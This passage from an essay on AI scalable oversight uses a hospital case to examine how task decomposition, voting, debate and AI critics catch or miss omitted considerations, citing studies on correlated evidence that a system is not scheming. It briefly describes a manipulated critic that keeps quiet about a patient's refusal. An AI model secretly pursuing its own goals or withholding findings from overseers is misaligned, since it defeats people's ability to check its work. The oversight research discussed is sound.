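Assigning copies different moral theories is an easy way to make them differ. The hospital could tell one team to consider how the move would affect everyone's welfare, and another to work through W. D. Ross's basic duties. The second team would ask about promises because keeping them is on Ross's list, even if its members were all copies of someone who usually forgets to consider them. The hospital could use both teams' questions without deciding which theory is right. However, the copies would still apply each theory with the same habits, and might all overlook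 what a duty requires in an unfamiliar case.

The results still have to be combined, however varied the framings are. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, where AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the new system is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The evidence looks strong if the papers are independent. But if they all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, the risk is much higher than it seems.

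Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers who have the same biases, and shared methods and assumptions. All three could apply to the hospital's teams. Comparing the teams two at a time might not expose the problem, because three or more results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated.

They also doubt that existing methods of splitting questions can handle this. Those methods assume that a person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but some subtasks, such as "How relevant is this experiment?", are open to dispute. The methods also lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that are correlated. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is true of the research they discuss. For Mr A, the care comparison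 is easier to judge than the whole case, but how much his refusal should count may be almost as hard to judge as the whole, however many teams the hospital asks.

### Voting on steps and voting on framings

Voting can correct errors very well when someone has already split the task correctly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, now old model.

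Each agent chose a single move. It saw the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If a sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples agree with one another, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.99, the system would probably make a mistake within the first hundred moves or so without voting. With a lead of three votes, it would have a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and with a lead of four, a 99% chance. The actual model had a higher p, so a lead of three was enough.

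This works only if p is above one half. Suppose 30% of an answerer's attempts to split the hospital's question mention promises. If voting continues until one kind of split leads by three votes, the chance of choosing a split that mentions promises falls from 30% to 7%. If 70% of attempts mentioned promises, voting would raise the chance to 93%. Voting therefore makes an omission more likely when more than half of the attempts share it, and less likely when fewer than half do.

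Even MAKER's tiny steps produced some shared errors. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, and the two wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues print for it both mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and chose the same illegal move. The system also discarded responses that were very long or had the wrong format, because these problems often accompanied confused reasoning. That filter could miss a set of subquestions that leaves out Mr A's wishes, since such a set can be short and correctly formatted.

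Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a strategy from having the insight to find one, and say that their main experiment tested only the former. In a smaller experiment, some agents proposed ways to split multiplication problems and others voted on them. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. But the voters could choose only among the proposed splits. If none of the hospital's candidate splits mentions the promise, the winning one won't either. The choice among valid splits also matters less in multiplication than in moral questions, because every valid way of splitting a product gives the same answer.

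### What an opponent can add

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or weaker model judges which is right. If both debaters have read Mr A's file, the one arguing against the move can tell the judge that Mr A refuses to go.

A formal version of debate shows where that objection belongs. To defend a conclusion s, a debater offers supporting statements and claims that they are enough to establish it. For the hospital, s is "the hospital should move Mr A", and the three supporting statements concern better care, the waiting patient's gain and the savings. The debater is also committed to a fourth claim:

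(s₁ and s₂ and s₃) implies s

The opponent may challenge any of the three supporting statements or the implication. The statements are true, so a good opponent challenges the implication. The other debater then has to explain why these benefits would justify moving a man who refuses to go, which means addressing the question the decomposer left out.

The same formal approach shows why debate may need less from the person asking. Ideal debate works if the question can be split well into parts small enough for the judge to check, because an ideal debater can find and present that split. HCH has to find the split itself. If something told HCH the right split at every node, it would be much like ideal debate. HCH could in principle try every possible split, and some researchers think such brute force is less absurd in a tree of perhaps 10³⁰ copies. But a copy would still have to recognise that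 the split mentioning promises was better than the others.

Real debaters have blind spots too, and two copies of one model may share them. If neither thinks of promises, the debate can be fair and thorough without either mentioning one. A debater also couldn't find the doctor's promise in the file, because nobody recorded it there.

Moral questions cause another problem for the formal version. Its judge should accept a claim only when very confident of it, and 80% is not enough. Hardly any list of reasons makes a contested moral conclusion that certain, so a strict judge might reject every argument for moving Mr A, even if moving him is right because the waiting patient is desperately ill. The hospital could avoid this by using the opponent to find missing questions and leaving the verdict to someone who weighs the answers.

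### Whether critics find omissions

A critic who sees the whole case has better evidence than answerer 1 but may still miss omissions. Fox and colleagues had AI judges compare medical notes with transcripts, and found that asking a judge eight times and combining its answers helped only slightly. Under their best instructions, a judge asked once scored the note with an omission below the intact version 58.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and asking eight times raised this to 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Repeated votes by one critic have the same limit as repeated framings by one person.

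Combining two methods that first list the facts in the transcript helped a little more. One used a single prompt, and the other worked in separate stages and could name the missing fact. Of 112 consultations, the single prompt flagged an omission in 77 and the staged method in 59. Together they flagged 84 and missed 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 17. This may be partly because some consultations had more planted omissions than others, which gave both methods more chances to catch one.

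People don't seem to share models' particular weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, about the same share as for other errors. This suggests that a careful human reader would often miss an omission too. It doesn't show that doctors are better critics than models, because the tasks differed.

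The instruction a critic receives probably matters too. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a necessary step from worked mathematics problems and asked four small models whether the answer followed. They accepted 78% to 99% of the altered solutions. Some of these acceptances are reasonable, because a reader can often fill in the missing step and see that the answer follows. But a critic asked only whether the hospital's verdict follows from its three answers might also fill in a missing step, by silently assuming that Mr A is willing. It is better to ask the critic, "What would you need to know before moving him?"

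### Whether judges act on what critics find

A correct objection doesn't help if the judge doesn't check it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In one condition, the judge saw only the stronger model's answer and its arguments for it. In the other, the judge also heard from a critic, another copy of the stronger model. The critic was free to agree with the answer, according to the paper on these experiments, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

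The critic improved the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made almost no difference in the other two. It helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals added almost nothing.

One example resembles the hospital's mistake. A program had to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, s. It rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample cases, found that they worked and accepted the program. The judge had checked carefully, but only the cases that the program's approach suggested. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program. The critic had found the missing condition,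 so the judge only had to check it.

In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for that case. Reviewers of this pairing found that the judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it worked without a critic, but in only 31% when it had one. A hospital manager could similarly dismiss an objection about Mr A by writing "patient's wishes considered" without talking to him. Elasky and colleagues chose problems with answers they could verify, and say they don't know whether the results apply to less clear-cut tasks.

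Human judges also benefited from debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement, didn't help.

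Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Larger panels, of up to seven AI judges, did no better than smaller ones. When all the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in mixed panels. This is a reason for the hospital to vary the judges as well as the teams, so that a judge who alone takes Mr A's refusal seriously isn't outnumbered by identical judges who don't.

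The judge in this study saw both statements from the start, so the study is good evidence that people can use an opponent's arguments, but not that an opponent will think of a consideration nobody has mentioned. An experiment that deliberately leaves out a moral consideration could measure these two abilities separately, by counting how often the critic names it and how often the judge then asks about it.

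### The cost of reading the whole case

A critic who reads everything loses some of the protection that splitting provides against manipulative text and against bias from knowing that the hospital wants the bed. Meyerson and colleagues say tiny subtasks have a safety advantage because each agent sees little and has little influence.

The hospital can recover part of that protection by letting the critic read the whole file but send the root only short factual questions, such as "Has Mr A agreed to go?" Other people would find the answers, and the critic would have no say in the verdict. A manipulated critic couldn't order the move, but it could still waste time with pointless questions or, more seriously, keep quiet about the refusal, which would look the same as finding nothing wrong.

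The arrangement can seem pointless for a single patient, because a critic who has read all of Mr A's file could advise on the whole decision, and the tree would mainly be a check on that advice. The regional authority has thousands of files, too many for one person to read, but someone can still read a few dozen in full.

Suppose one patient in five refuses to move, and a critic who reads a whole file notices a refusal 30% of the time. Each file then has a 6% chance of alerting the authority that its question left out patients' wishes. After 50 files, the chance that at least one has done so is

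1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The authority could then add a question about patients' wishes for everyone, including patients whose files the critic never read. If only one file in a hundred recorded a doctor's promise, the critic would have a 14% chance of noticing one in the same 50 readings. If the critic never notices promises, reading more files won't help, so the authority should divide the files among different readers.
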